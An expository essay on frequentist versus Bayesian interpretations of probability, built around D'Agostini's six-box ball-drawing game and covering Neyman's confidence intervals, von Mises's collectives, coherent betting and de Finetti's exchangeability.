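# The long-run definition of probability in finite samples, and how it can conflict with what is already known

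## Frequencies, limits and the six-box game

Probability theory assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to events. Mathematicians largely agree on the rules for combining these numbers but disagree about what they mean. In the frequency interpretation, a probability is a fact about how often something happens in a series of trials. John Venn developed this interpretation in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises in the twentieth. In the Bayesian interpretation, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, a probability measures how strongly someone expects an event, given the information they have.

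Frequentists and Bayesians assign the same probability to heads for a fair coin. Their answers differ when there are few trials or when someone already knows something about the setup. The Italian physicist Giulio D'Agostini has argued since the 1990s that frequencies are a poor guide to probability in those conditions, and he uses a simple game with boxes and balls to show this.

### Relative frequency, its limit, and Bernoulli's theorem

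Suppose six coin tosses come out tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads. The relative frequency of heads is the number of heads so far divided by the number of tosses so far. After each toss in turn, it is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3. In general, if an event E has occurred k(n) times in the first n trials, its relative frequency is k(n)/n. This describes only trials that have already happened, so there is nothing uncertain about it.

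One could stop there and call the tally the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* labels that view finite frequentism and lists its odd consequences: a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of 0 or 1, whatever its shape, and every coin tossed an odd number of times is biased. Partly for such reasons Venn, Reichenbach and von Mises moved to an unending series of trials:

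$$P(E) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{k(n)}{n}$$

In the long-run definition, P(E) is the limit of the frequency of E as the number of trials grows. "Limit" has its ordinary meaning from calculus, so for any margin, however small, there is some trial after which the frequency always stays within that margin of P(E). Real series end, so the definition usually concerns the value the frequency would approach if the trials went on forever. The statistician Philip Dawid points out in *On Individual Risk* (2018) that nobody can observe infinitely many trials, so even the existence of the limit is an assumption, though the behaviour of real frequencies lends it some support.

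People often run this definition together with a theorem that Jacob Bernoulli proved in Basel and that appeared in 1713, eight years after his death. Take independent trials, each with the same probability p of success, and let k(n) be the number of successes in the first n. Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, restates the result in modern notation. It amounts to this: for any small margin ε and any large number c, there is a number of trials n₀ such that

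$$P\left(p - \varepsilon \le \frac{k(n)}{n} \le p + \varepsilon\right) > \frac{c}{c+1} \quad \text{for all } n \ge n_0$$

With c = 1000, the probability that the frequency differs from p by more than ε is below 1 in 1001. For a fair coin, the chance that the frequency of heads falls outside the range from 40% to 60% is about 3.5% in a hundred tosses and less than one in a billion in a thousand. The chance never reaches zero, because even a thousand heads in a row is possible, with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰.

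The observed frequency comes from a finite number of trials, whereas the limit is a property of a series nobody will ever finish. Bernoulli's theorem assumes a probability p, and its conclusion contains another probability. D'Agostini (1999) argues in *Teaching statistics in the physics curriculum* that the theorem therefore cannot justify the long-run definition. He quotes Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did most to develop the theory of probability as personal belief, who objected that the same thing cannot serve first as a definition and then as a theorem, and that the definition makes certain what the theorem makes only very probable. In *Probability, propensity and probabilities of propensities (and of probabilities)* (2016), D'Agostini goes further and denies that the frequency "tends to" p at all. This is a little too strong, because a later and stronger version of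 the theorem covers the whole infinite series, and under it the frequency does converge to p with probability 1. Exceptions are still conceivable, since a fair coin could land heads forever.

The theorem also gives lottery players no reason to expect a "late" number to catch up, because later results dilute an early imbalance without reversing it. Suppose a fair coin lands heads on its first ten tosses. The expected number of heads in the next 990 tosses is 495, as it would be after any other start, so the expected frequency over all 1,000 tosses is 505/1000, or 50.5%.

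### Frequentist probability and frequentist statistics

The word "frequentist" also describes an approach to statistics in which a good method of testing or estimating is one that performs well over repeated experiments. Jerzy Neyman, who did much to create this approach, treats it and the frequency theory of probability as separate theories in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977). He admired von Mises's attempt to build probability on frequencies but preferred Andrei Kolmogorov's axiomatic theory. He was concerned with rules for adjusting actions to observations, and with how often those rules lead to error. The experiments need not be repetitions of the same one. Neyman imagines a long, mixed sequence of problems from astronomy, highway traffic, radiation biology and other fields. Across all of them, the relative frequency of the more serious kind of error will come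 close to the average of the error rates that the researchers chose to accept.

A person can hold either view without the other. Dawid thinks the name "frequentist" is misleading for the statistical method, because a 5% error rate makes sense as the chance of error in this one application, with no imagined repetitions. Conversely, someone who defines probability by long-run frequency can still use Bayes' theorem when the starting probabilities are themselves frequencies. Neyman's example is a clinic that measures blood sugar in thousands of patients. The true values vary from patient to patient, and if the clinic knew their distribution, it could use Bayes' theorem to improve each patient's estimate. His practical worry is that the clinic sees only error-prone measurements and so has trouble working out the distribution.

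Frequentists also disagree about what their method is for. The statistician Larry Wasserman wrote that its goal is to "construct procedures with frequency guarantees". The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Comments on Wasserman's "what is Bayesian/frequentist inference?"* (2012), urges her colleagues to drop that summary if it means that the direct aim is to have tools that rarely err in some long run.

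### The rules of the game

D'Agostini plays the six-box game with real boxes in front of an audience. Each box holds five balls. Box 0 has no white balls and five black, box 1 has one white and four black, and so on up to box 5, which has five white. The white share of a box is the proportion of its balls that are white, which is also the chance of drawing white from that box. For the six boxes it is 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%.

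Someone picks one of the six boxes at random. A player then repeatedly draws a ball from it, notes the colour and puts the ball back. Before each draw, the audience has to say which box it is and what colour will come next. Nobody may look inside. D'Agostini intends this as a model of measurement, in which the number of white balls corresponds to a physical quantity and the colours drawn correspond to the readings. He compares the ban on looking to the fact that a physicist cannot open an electron and read its mass off a label. At the end he returns the box unopened to the others and shuffles them, to the audience's visible disappointment.

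Before any draw, each of the six boxes has a probability of 1/6. White and black are also equally probable, since the boxes together hold fifteen balls of each colour. The probability of 1/2 for white is an average over the boxes, none of which is half white.

### The first draw

The first ball is white. What should a player now think about the box?

The calculation uses three kinds of probability. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before taking the data into account, here 1/6 for each box. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data actually observed, here j/5 for box j, because j of its five balls are white. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in, and Bayes' theorem gives it from the other two:

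$$P(\text{box } j \mid \text{white}) = \frac{P(\text{white} \mid \text{box } j)\, P(\text{box } j)}{\sum_i P(\text{white} \mid \text{box } i)\, P(\text{box } i)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". The denominator adds up the numerators for all six boxes, so that the posteriors sum to 1.

| Box | Prior | Likelihood of white | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
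| 1 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/30 | 1/15 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2/5 | 2/30 | 2/15 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 3/30 | 3/15 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 4/5 | 4/30 | 4/15 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1 | 5/30 | 5/15 |
| Sum | 1 | | 1/2 | 1 |

The probability of box j becomes j/15. Box 0 is permanently ruled out, box 1 has dropped from about 17% to under 7%, and box 5 has doubled to 33%.

The predictive probability is the probability of the next outcome, averaged over the hypotheses with their current probabilities as weights. For a second white ball it is

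$$\sum_{j=0}^{5} \frac{j}{5} \cdot \frac{j}{15} = \frac{1+4+9+16+25}{75} = \frac{11}{15} \approx 73\%$$

up from 1/2 before the first draw.

According to D'Agostini, audiences never get this number at first. Most people see that box 0 is impossible, treat the other five as equally probable, count fifteen white balls among the remaining twenty-five, and answer 60%. Their mistake is to treat the five boxes as equally probable. A white ball is easier to get from box 5 than from box 1, so drawing one is evidence for box 5 over box 1 as well as proof against box 0. At the start all thirty balls had the same chance of being drawn, so the white ball drawn is equally likely to be any of the fifteen white ones, of which five are in box 5 and only one is in box 1. D'Agostini persuades his audiences with an extreme case. After twenty white draws in a row anybody would be nearly sure of box 5 (the calculation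 gives 98.9%), so each draw must contribute a little.

In some games, 60% is correct. In one, someone removes box 0 before the random pick, and the question is about the first draw. Another follows from a variant that D'Agostini describes, in which someone fills a single box with five balls taken blindly from a large bag containing equal numbers of white and black balls. A mixed box is then more probable from the start, with priors of 1/32, 5/32, 10/32, 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32 for 0 to 5 white balls. After one white draw, the most probable content is three white balls, and the predictive probability of another white is exactly 3/5. The likelihoods are the same as before, so the difference between 73% and 60% comes entirely from knowing how the box was prepared.

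D'Agostini (2000), in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability Some Comments on Common Misconceptions*, uses the figure of 73% to argue against the frequency view. If a player keeps drawing from the chosen box, the frequency of white will approach 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, not 73%. D'Agostini concludes that the figure describes a state of mind rather than a physical property of the box, and leaves the reader to work out whether this conflicts with Bernoulli's theorem.

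The theorem does not apply here because it requires independent trials with the same known p, and for a player who does not know the box, each draw changes the probability of the next. But 73% is still a long-run frequency in a different reference class (the set or series of trials within which one counts). In 3,000 plays of the whole game, including the random choice of box, each box comes up 500 times on average. For boxes 0 to 5, the first ball is white in an average of 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 of those plays, a total of 1,500. The second ball is also white in an average of 0, 20, 80, 180, 320 and 500 of them, a total of 1,100. The second ball is therefore white in 1,100/1,500, or 11/15, of the plays in which the first was white, which is about 73%. D'Agostini is right that this number is not a property of the box on the table, but a frequentist who counts over plays of the game can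 reach it too.

### Estimates and intervals

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. For example, the observed frequency k(n)/n is an estimator of the white share. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value allowed by the model that makes the observed data most probable. After one white ball, the maximum likelihood estimate of the white share is 100%, because box 5 always gives white.

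A confidence interval comes from a rule that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, whatever the true value is. This share is called the rule's coverage. The percentage describes the rule, and Neyman warns against applying it to a particular interval the rule has produced. If the rule yields the interval from 1 to 3 and the true value is 5, the probability that 5 lies between 1 and 3 is zero. A credible interval contains the true value with a stated posterior probability, so its percentage does apply to the particular interval, given the prior.

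One draw from the mystery box is enough to compare the frequentist and Bayesian approaches. Suppose a player names boxes 2 to 5 after seeing white and boxes 0 to 3 after seeing black. If the box was picked fairly from the six, the posterior probability that the named set includes it is 14/15 either way, or about 93%. The course notes *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* suggest grading such Bayesian answers by their coverage. The rule is always right if the true box is 0, 2, 3 or 5, and right in 80% of repetitions if it is 1 or 4. A frequentist can guarantee 80% without assuming anything about how the box was chosen, while the Bayesian 93% is the average coverage when all six boxes are equally likely.

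### The charge against frequency

D'Agostini expects readers to object that the frequency of white eventually approaches the proportion of white in the box, and replies that a definition for infinitely many trials is of little practical use. D'Agostini adds that when the number of draws is finite, "though large", the convergence of the frequency is "far poorer than the Bayesian solution", and the frequency can be "in paradoxical contradiction with the available status of information".

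The contradiction arises, for example, if the first ball is white and the next nine are black. The frequency of white is then 10%, but the first draw ruled out box 0, and every other box has at least 20% white balls. Both complaints are about using k(n)/n as an estimate after a limited number of draws, whereas the long-run definition equates probability with the limit of k(n)/n. Someone who accepts that definition can estimate the limit in another way, for instance by maximum likelihood among the six boxes.

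## The case for long-run frequency

D'Agostini's examples concern what to conclude from a few draws, but frequentists began by observing that large collections of events are far more regular than their members. In *The Logic of Chance* (third edition, 1888), Venn calls such a collection a series, which "combines individual irregularity with aggregate regularity". In one of his examples, two newborn children in three die before the age of 63. He takes this as a statement about a long succession of children, so a batch of thirty need not include exactly twenty who die before that age.

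Only proportions become regular in this way. As a fair coin is tossed more times, the gap between the numbers of heads and tails tends to grow, even as the gap between their proportions shrinks. The chance that the numbers differ by six or more is about 11% in ten tosses and about 87% in a thousand.

Venn also thought that most real series eventually change. He put the average length of life in England at perhaps forty years and believed it had been shorter a century earlier, so a statistician can go wrong by collecting records of too many deaths as well as too few. He thought only games of chance were steady enough for rigorous inference.

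### Von Mises's collective

John Maynard Keynes complained in 1921 that he could find no careful account of the frequency theory to criticise, according to a reference article from EBSCO. Von Mises had begun to publish one in 1919. In a 1940 address to statisticians, von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, explained its central idea, the collective. This is an endless sequence of results from repeated trials that satisfies two axioms:

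- **Convergence.** The relative frequency of each possible result has a limit.
- **Randomness.** That limit stays the same in any subsequence that a place selection picks out. A place selection is a rule that decides whether to include a trial from its position and the results before it, without using the trial's own result.

Taking only the tosses that follow three tails is a place selection, and so is betting only after three losses. The axiom of randomness is a mathematical version of the fact that such betting systems do not work. It excludes the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, because a gambler who bets on every second trial always wins, even though the limiting frequency of ones is 1/2.

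The axiom also implies the multiplication rule. Let p be the limiting frequency of ones. By the axiom, the frequency of ones is still p among the trials that come immediately after a one. Two ones in a row therefore occur with frequency p × p = p², as they should for independent trials, whereas they never occur in the alternating sequence.

The word "any" in the second axiom cannot be taken literally. For every sequence of zeros and ones, some set of positions contains only the ones, so no sequence could keep its limit under every possible selection. Von Mises relied on proofs by Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland that if the selection rules are listed in advance, even in an infinitely long list, some sequences keep their limits under every rule on the list. All the rules that anyone could write down in a given language fit on one such list, so the restriction excludes little.

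Von Mises applied probability only to mass phenomena, meaning repeatable events and large populations. He refused to ask how probable it is that Napoleon was a real person and not a solar myth. Neyman quotes an earlier book in which von Mises also refused to say how probable another war between Germany and Liberia was. Neither question concerns one item in a uniform run of observations. People use "probable" for such cases, but they also use "energy" in ways that physicists ignore, and von Mises thought this did physics no harm. The restriction ensures that every probability refers to something one can count. The drawback is that a single event has no probability of its own, and can have different probabilities as a member of different collectives.

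Von Mises answered the objection that every real sequence is finite by saying that every real straight line is finite too. Geometers still use infinite lines, and could not define parallels without them. According to notes on the Academic Logbook blog (2014), he compares probabilities to physical constants, and the law of large numbers to the conservation of energy, in his book *Probability, Statistics and Truth*.

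Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, develops the comparison with measurement. Suppose a magnetic field gives a reading of 0.5 tesla many times and then jumps to 0.7. Physicists look for a change in the conditions or a fault in the instrument, rather than conclude that the field had no definite strength before. Vervoort thinks a frequency that fails to settle calls for the same response, because the settling of frequencies is among the best-confirmed facts in science. He drops the infinite limit from his own definition and refers instead to a probability measured to a stated precision. This is probably wise, since a limit by itself sets no margin of error for a finite run, as critics of von Mises have stressed.

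Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, reports a consensus among philosophers that the frequency interpretation is untenable, though it remains popular with statisticians. He tries to defend it by defining probabilities as the long-run frequencies that almost all initial conditions of a physical system would produce.

### Single cases and Reichenbach's posit

People still have to act on single events. Venn pointed out that someone who half believes a coin will land heads is wrong either way, because they expected heads too little if it lands heads and too much if it doesn't. He would still bet five to one against a die showing an ace, even if nobody was ever going to throw it again, because such bets break even over a long series. The series can include different kinds of events. Venn argued that if a man buys one annuity, insures one railway journey and enters one lottery, valuing each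 chance correctly, his gains and losses will roughly balance over a lifetime of such decisions. He called these mixed sequences "cross-series".

Reichenbach gave a fuller account in *The Theory of Probability*, first published in the 1930s. He used the word "posit" for a statement that someone treats as true without knowing whether it is, as a gambler does when backing a horse. Suppose a player knows that 80% of the items in a box are white. The best posit about the next draw is "white", and a player who always makes it will be right 80% of the time in the long run. A player who says "white" on a random four draws in five, and "not white" on the rest, will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Reichenbach called the 80% the weight of the posit. The weight comes from the series of draws, and people apply it to a single draw because doing so makes them right most often. When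 an event belongs to several reference classes, he recommended using the narrowest one with reliable statistics.

The frequency in the series must itself be estimated, and for this Reichenbach used a second kind of posit. If 36% of the trials so far have been successes, his rule posits that the limit is close to 36% and revises the figure as more results come in. He argued that if the series has a limit, the rule will eventually come within any chosen margin of it and stay there, and if the series has no limit, no method can find one. He did not claim that the posit is probably true. This is a real argument but a weak one, because the rule "observed frequency plus 1/n", where n is the number of trials, also reaches the limit eventually, as do countless other rules that give different estimates from the same trials.

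Reichenbach restricted the rule to cases where nothing is known about how probable the different limits are. In the six-box game, the player knows how often each box gets picked, and Reichenbach accepted using Bayes' theorem with such frequencies. His rule therefore does not require a player who has drawn one white ball and nine black ones to posit a limit of 10%.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1977), in *Relative Frequencies*, rejects Reichenbach's definition because limiting frequencies break some of the standard axioms of probability. But he defends what he sees as its core, that statistical theories in physics make claims only about actual frequencies. He also proves that for any list of probabilities within a single model, even an infinite list, some long run of outcomes has exactly those frequencies.

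### Neyman's guarantee

Neyman's case for frequentist statistics does not depend on defining probability as a limit. In its classic version, Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, considers a fixed but unknown number θ and some data X that vary from one experiment to the next. A rule turns the data into a lower limit L(X) and an upper limit U(X). For a 95% confidence interval, he requires that

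$$P\big(L(X) \le \theta \le U(X) \mid \theta\big) = 0.95 \quad \text{for every possible } \theta$$

In this formula the limits are random and θ is not.

One of Neyman's later examples shows how to build such a rule, with 90% in place of 95%. A device produces ten independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ. Let M be the largest. The probability that M is below some value t is (t/θ)¹⁰, because all ten numbers must be below t. This equals 10% when t is 0.794θ. So in 90% of experiments M lies between 0.794θ and θ, and then θ lies between M and 1.26M. If the largest number is 200, the interval runs from 200 to 252. The calculation works for every θ, so the rule doesn't require knowing which values of θ are more probable.

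Neyman had a computer simulate a hundred such experiments, twenty at each of five values of θ, and close to 90% of the intervals contained the true value. Intervals based on the average of the ten numbers contained it equally often, but they are nearly three times as long on average, so coverage cannot be the only standard for choosing a rule.

Scientists often told Neyman that a figure like 95% means something only to a person who repeats the same experiment many times. He thought this was a plain mistake, since his long run is a mixed sequence of different problems. A statistician who uses a 95% rule on a thousand of them has a 0.95 chance of a correct interval each time. If the problems are independent, the expected number of correct intervals is 950, with a standard deviation of

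$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 6.9$$

The actual number will be between 930 and 970 with probability above 99%. This doesn't require anyone to repeat an experiment or go on forever. It is Venn's cross-series again, with a success rate the statistician fixes in advance.

The argument assumes that the statistician's models are right and that real frequencies come close to the calculated probabilities. Neyman called the second assumption an empirical law and said that numerous experiments had confirmed it. He added that making it hold in a given case takes some work. For example, someone who wants heads half the time needs a well-balanced coin and a good way of tossing it.

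People with different opinions can accept the same guarantee. Suppose one player is nearly sure of box 5 and another favours box 2. Write π_j for the probability that either of them gives to box j. If a rule has 95% coverage for each box, its overall chance of success is

$$\sum_j \pi_j \times 0.95 = 0.95$$

whatever the values of π_j, because they add up to 1. Neyman in fact started out by giving θ an unknown prior and looking for intervals whose success rate did not depend on it. A student, Churchill Eisenhart, remarked that the theory would look nicer without the prior, and Neyman took it out.

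Von Mises considered this the decisive idea behind confidence intervals. After a comment from Wald, he added that the boxes need not be picked at random, so the guarantee holds however someone chooses them. He also saw that the guarantee can be of very little use. Suppose a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ, and θ is known to be at most 1. One valid 90% rule places θ between x and 10x. If x is 0.3, the rule gives a range of 0.3 to 3, although θ is certain to be between 0.3 and 1. The two players can likewise agree on the rule beforehand and still disagree about a particular interval once they have seen the balls.

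### Working with a finite sample

Neyman joked that the discoverer of stable frequencies was the first crook to load a die. The crook must have realised that how often a die lands on each side is a measurable property, like its size or weight. Neyman described the scientific version in three steps. First, researchers find frequencies that look stable. Second, they guess a chance mechanism that would produce those frequencies and test the guess. Third, they work out how to act on their observations.

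Suppose someone draws 100 balls from a box, putting each one back, and 36 are white. The estimate of the white share is 36%. The standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{100}} = 0.048$$

or 4.8 percentage points. Going about two standard errors either way gives an approximate 95% confidence interval from 27% to 45%. If the box is one of D'Agostini's six, 40% is the only possible white share in that range, and a frequentist would name box 2. Neyman's 1937 paper notes that statisticians of the time hardly ever published an estimate without such a margin. He took this as a sign that they had wanted intervals all along.

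A frequentist would also check the model, which assumes that the share of white balls stays the same and that the draws are independent. Suppose 20 of the first 50 balls were white and 16 of the last 50. The frequencies differ by 8 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference is 9.6 points, so the difference is not suspicious. The frequentist could also compare the draws that follow a white ball with those that follow a black one. A large difference might mean that the player was not mixing the balls properly. Both checks apply von Mises's place selections to a finite record.

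Such checks can overturn a result, because the claim that a process was random is a claim about the world that data can refute. In a five-year American cloud-seeding experiment called Whitetop, rainfall was about 20% lower on days with seeding, over an area larger than the United Kingdom. The organisers said they had properly randomised the choice of days, and Neyman at first believed the finding. He and his colleagues then found that in places 90 to 180 miles away, less rain had fallen on the days with seeding even in the hours before seeding began. Seeding could not have caused that, and chance was a poor explanation, so Neyman concluded that something had gone wrong with the randomisation. He suspected that crews had stayed on the ground in stormy weather.

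Frequentists still have to make some personal choices. In a test of whether a food additive causes cancer, the manufacturer may most want to avoid a false alarm, while consumers may most want to avoid missing a real danger. Neyman accepted that the two might set up the test differently. In his view, the choice of which error matters more is subjective, but the error rates that follow from it are objective.

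### Why a fixed hypothesis gets no probability

A drawback of this definition is that a frequentist will not say how probable a particular hypothesis is. Neyman's example in 1937 was the average income of people living in London in 1935. Either it was between £100 and £300 or it was not, so the probability is one or zero, and a calculation that gives anything in between must be wrong or belong to a different theory of probability. Similarly, no random process decides the thousandth decimal of π, even if someone does not know the digit. A digit picked at random from a long stretch of π does have a probability of taking a given value, because the random selection can be repeated.

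Neyman regarded other theories of probability as legitimate. He compared them to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, and acknowledged that Harold Jeffreys, a leading Bayesian, had a theory that allows probabilities for fixed quantities. His objection was practical. Most unknown quantities are constants with no distribution that could serve as a prior, and when there is one, researchers rarely know it. If they invent a prior, nothing ensures that their posterior probabilities will match any frequency. In the six-box game, for instance, the player's 73% probability of a second white ball would be wrong if someone had filled the box blindly from the large bag.

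An old puzzle that Neyman discusses shows the difficulty with treating all possibilities as equally probable. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/2 if one picks a direction at random and then the chord's distance from the centre, but 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random on the circle. Neyman considered both answers correct, since they describe different experiments. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a procedure, and nobody can specify one for a constant of nature.

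Ronald Fisher (1922), who later fought bitterly with Neyman over much else, agreed with him here. He called the Bayesian method of his day, then known as inverse probability, an "impenetrable jungle", and blamed its survival on the habit of using the same words for a true value and its estimate. Neyman went further and gave up the idea that data determine how strongly people should believe something. He preferred to speak of "inductive behavior", in which the statistician acts as if θ is in the interval, knowing how often such actions are mistaken. Others, such as the physicist Frank Porter, treat the interval simply as a description of the measurement.

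The refusal applies only to hypotheses that have no frequency. Von Mises thought some statisticians' hostility to Bayes' theorem was completely unfounded. He said the theorem gives a complete answer if the prior is known, and otherwise gives an answer only if there is a great deal of data. In the six-box game, the random choice of a box supplies the prior. The electron's mass has no such prior, because nobody drew it at random from a known set of masses.

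## The case for probability as belief based on information

Physicists talk about the probability that a constant of nature lies in a given range. D'Agostini (1995), in *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, notes that most do so for the mass of the top quark even while believing that probability is the limit of a frequency. A Bayesian can talk this way consistently, because people can be more or less sure of any statement, whether it is about a constant, a future draw or the weather in Rome on the day of the battle of Waterloo.

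The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used probability like this two centuries ago. A colleague had calculated that the Sun is 3,512 times as heavy as Saturn, and Laplace put the odds at 11,000 to 1 that the error was less than one per cent. (The modern figure is about 3,498, so he would have won.)

Such probabilities change with the evidence. Until 1994, a physicist could look up the gravitational constant and assign a 95% probability to the range from 6.6709 to 6.6743, in the usual units. Then three laboratories published new measurements, which disagreed with one another and all fell outside that range. The constant had not changed, but D'Agostini thought the probability of the range had dropped dramatically.

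De Finetti summed up this view in the slogan "Probability does not exist." Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, says he was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world, and complains that people routinely take the slogan as a denial of probability itself. In a 1974 preface, quoted in the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, de Finetti allowed people to be uncertain even about things they could work out but haven't bothered to. They can therefore reasonably bet on the thousandth decimal of π, to which Neyman refused to give a probability between zero and one.

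### Coherent bets

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and de Finetti in Italy independently found a way to measure degrees of belief so that they could be used in calculations. The philosopher Donald Gillies explains the method in *The subjective theory*. Someone names a price for a ticket that pays £1 if an event happens, and an opponent then decides whether that person has to buy or sell the ticket at that price. Since they don't know which it will be, they do best to name the price they think is fair. A price of 30p means a probability of 30%. De Finetti used to collect such prices from his students for Italian football matches. He also let the porter take part, who knew more about football than anyone else and nearly always did best.

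A set of prices is incoherent if the opponent can combine bets so that the person loses whatever happens. D'Agostini finds something like this in his audiences. He puts an open box with five white and five black balls next to the mystery box and offers a prize for drawing white from either. Many people prefer the open box, and still prefer it after he changes the winning colour to black. Suppose they price two £1 tickets on the mystery box, one for white and one for black, at 45p each. An opponent can buy both for 90p and collect £1 whichever colour comes out.

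A similar combination works against players who give the popular answer of 60% for a second white ball. By the rules of the six-box game, the first ball is white with probability 1/2. The probability that the first two are both white is the average of (j/5)² over the six boxes, or 11/30. Suppose a player accepts these two figures but also thinks that, if the first ball is white, the second has a 60% chance of being white. Before the first draw, the opponent proposes three bets, each at a price the player considers fair:

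| Bet | Both white | White, then black | First black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player pays £11 for a ticket worth £30 if both are white | +£19 | −£11 | −£11 |
| Player sells for £18 a ticket worth £30 if the second is white; bet off if the first is black | −£12 | +£18 | 0 |
| Player sells for £9 a ticket worth £18 if the first is white | −£9 | −£9 | +£9 |
| Total | −£2 | −£2 | −£2 |

The player loses £2 in every case. If the second ticket's price were £22, which corresponds to a probability of 11/15 or 73%, no combination of these bets would guarantee a loss. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that, in general, prices are coherent if and only if they obey the ordinary rules of probability. The "if" part holds because, when prices obey the rules, the opponent's average winnings are zero when calculated with those prices as probabilities, so the opponent cannot win in every case.

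The player could also avoid the loss by lowering the price of the first ticket from £11 to £9. The three prices would then be right for a box that someone had filled blindly from the large bag. Both sets of prices are coherent, and choosing between them requires knowing how the box was prepared.

The weak point of the argument is that the player must buy and sell at the same price. Gillies notes that real share dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling. A cautious player who would buy the ticket on white at 45p but sell it only at 55p avoids a sure loss without having one exact probability for white. De Finetti accepted that exact degrees of belief are a fiction, but he thought it as useful as treating a measured length as an exact number.

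The player makes all three bets before the first draw, so coherence alone does not require them to keep their price at 73% after they see a white ball. But it is hard to think of a good reason to change the price if they have learnt only that the ball was white.

Late in life, de Finetti gave up on betting as a basis for probability because he had come to think it belonged to the theory of games. He preferred to score people's forecasts with a penalty for error. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) starts from preferences instead. One of its five axioms is that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, must like A at least as much as C. Together, the axioms imply that degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, so the case for those rules doesn't depend on a willingness to gamble.

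### Jaynes and equal information

Coherent players can disagree completely. One may be nearly sure of box 5 and another of box 2, and no opponent can guarantee that either will lose. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes thought this left too much to opinion. He wanted any two people with the same prior information to assign the same prior probabilities, and he called priors that merely express opinions "basically arbitrary and undefined". His requirement is common sense in the six-box game, where everyone knows that the box was picked at random and so should start from 1/6.

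His demand is harder to meet when people know less. Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, imagines an urn with two balls, each of which may be white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. Laplace takes the two remaining possibilities, one white ball or two, as equally probable beforehand. The observed draws had a probability of 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the posteriors are 1/5 and 4/5, and the next ball is white with probability

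$$\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{4}{5} \times 1 = \frac{9}{10}$$

But one could equally well start by giving each ball an independent, even chance of being white. An urn with one white ball is then twice as probable as an urn with two, because either ball could be the white one, and the answer drops from 90% to 5/6, or about 83%. So two people who have the same information and are both trying to be neutral can reach different answers. Jaynes would need to know more about how the urn was filled to say which is right.

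D'Agostini (2000), in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability*, defends subjective probability against Jaynes, who he thinks confuses "subjective" with "arbitrary". People who must be ready to bet in either direction have to consider everything they know, including that others offer different odds. D'Agostini also finds it naive to demand that different people assign equal probabilities, since no two people know exactly the same things. Jaynes wanted to start from complete ignorance, and D'Agostini asks when a person would be in that state, at conception or at birth. He accepts that a prior with as little information as possible can be useful in particular applications, but he worries that people who stick to standard priors discard real knowledge for mathematical convenience.

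In practice the two are closer than this suggests, because D'Agostini also expects people with the same information to agree. He calls the probabilities they share intersubjective, and thinks many supposedly objective probabilities are of this kind. For example, a textbook formula gives the probability that a nitrogen molecule at room temperature moves at 400 to 500 metres per second. A physicist who had to bet on the first molecule to reach a real detector would hesitate, check the apparatus, and perhaps reconsider after ten measurements. The textbook figure is correct if the model fits the gas in the vessel, and the physicist isn't certain that it does.

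### Exchangeable draws

If probabilities are opinions, it is not obvious why they should follow observed frequencies, as everyone's do for dice and radioactive atoms. De Finetti explained this with the idea of exchangeability. Someone treats a series of events as exchangeable if the probability they give to any sequence of results depends only on the number of each kind, not on their order. In the six-box game, the sequences white-white-black, white-black-white and black-white-white each have a probability of 1/15, rather than the 1/8 they would have if the draws were independent with an even chance of white. The draws are not independent for the player, because each one is evidence about the box and so about the next draw.

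By de Finetti's representation theorem, anyone who treats an infinite series of yes-or-no events as exchangeable must bet exactly like someone who believes that the events have a fixed but unknown chance, that the trials are independent given that chance, and that its possible values have certain prior probabilities. In the six-box game, the unknown chance is the white share, and each box has a prior of 1/6. The theorem also applies when there is no box, and to people who don't believe in unknown chances at all. They too must give a probability of 1 to the frequency approaching some limit, which is what von Mises used to define probability, and their prior is in effect their opinion about the value of that limit.

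In *The notion of subjective probability*, Galavotti thinks that exchangeability connects frequency with degree of belief, and that subjective probability could not win over statisticians until de Finetti had connected them. Exchangeability also lets people calculate with chances they don't believe in. The statistician David Spiegelhalter recommends much the same attitude in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025). He thinks almost any numerical probability, whether in a scientific paper or a weather forecast, is a construction based on judgements and often doubtful assumptions, but that it is useful to act as if probability existed.

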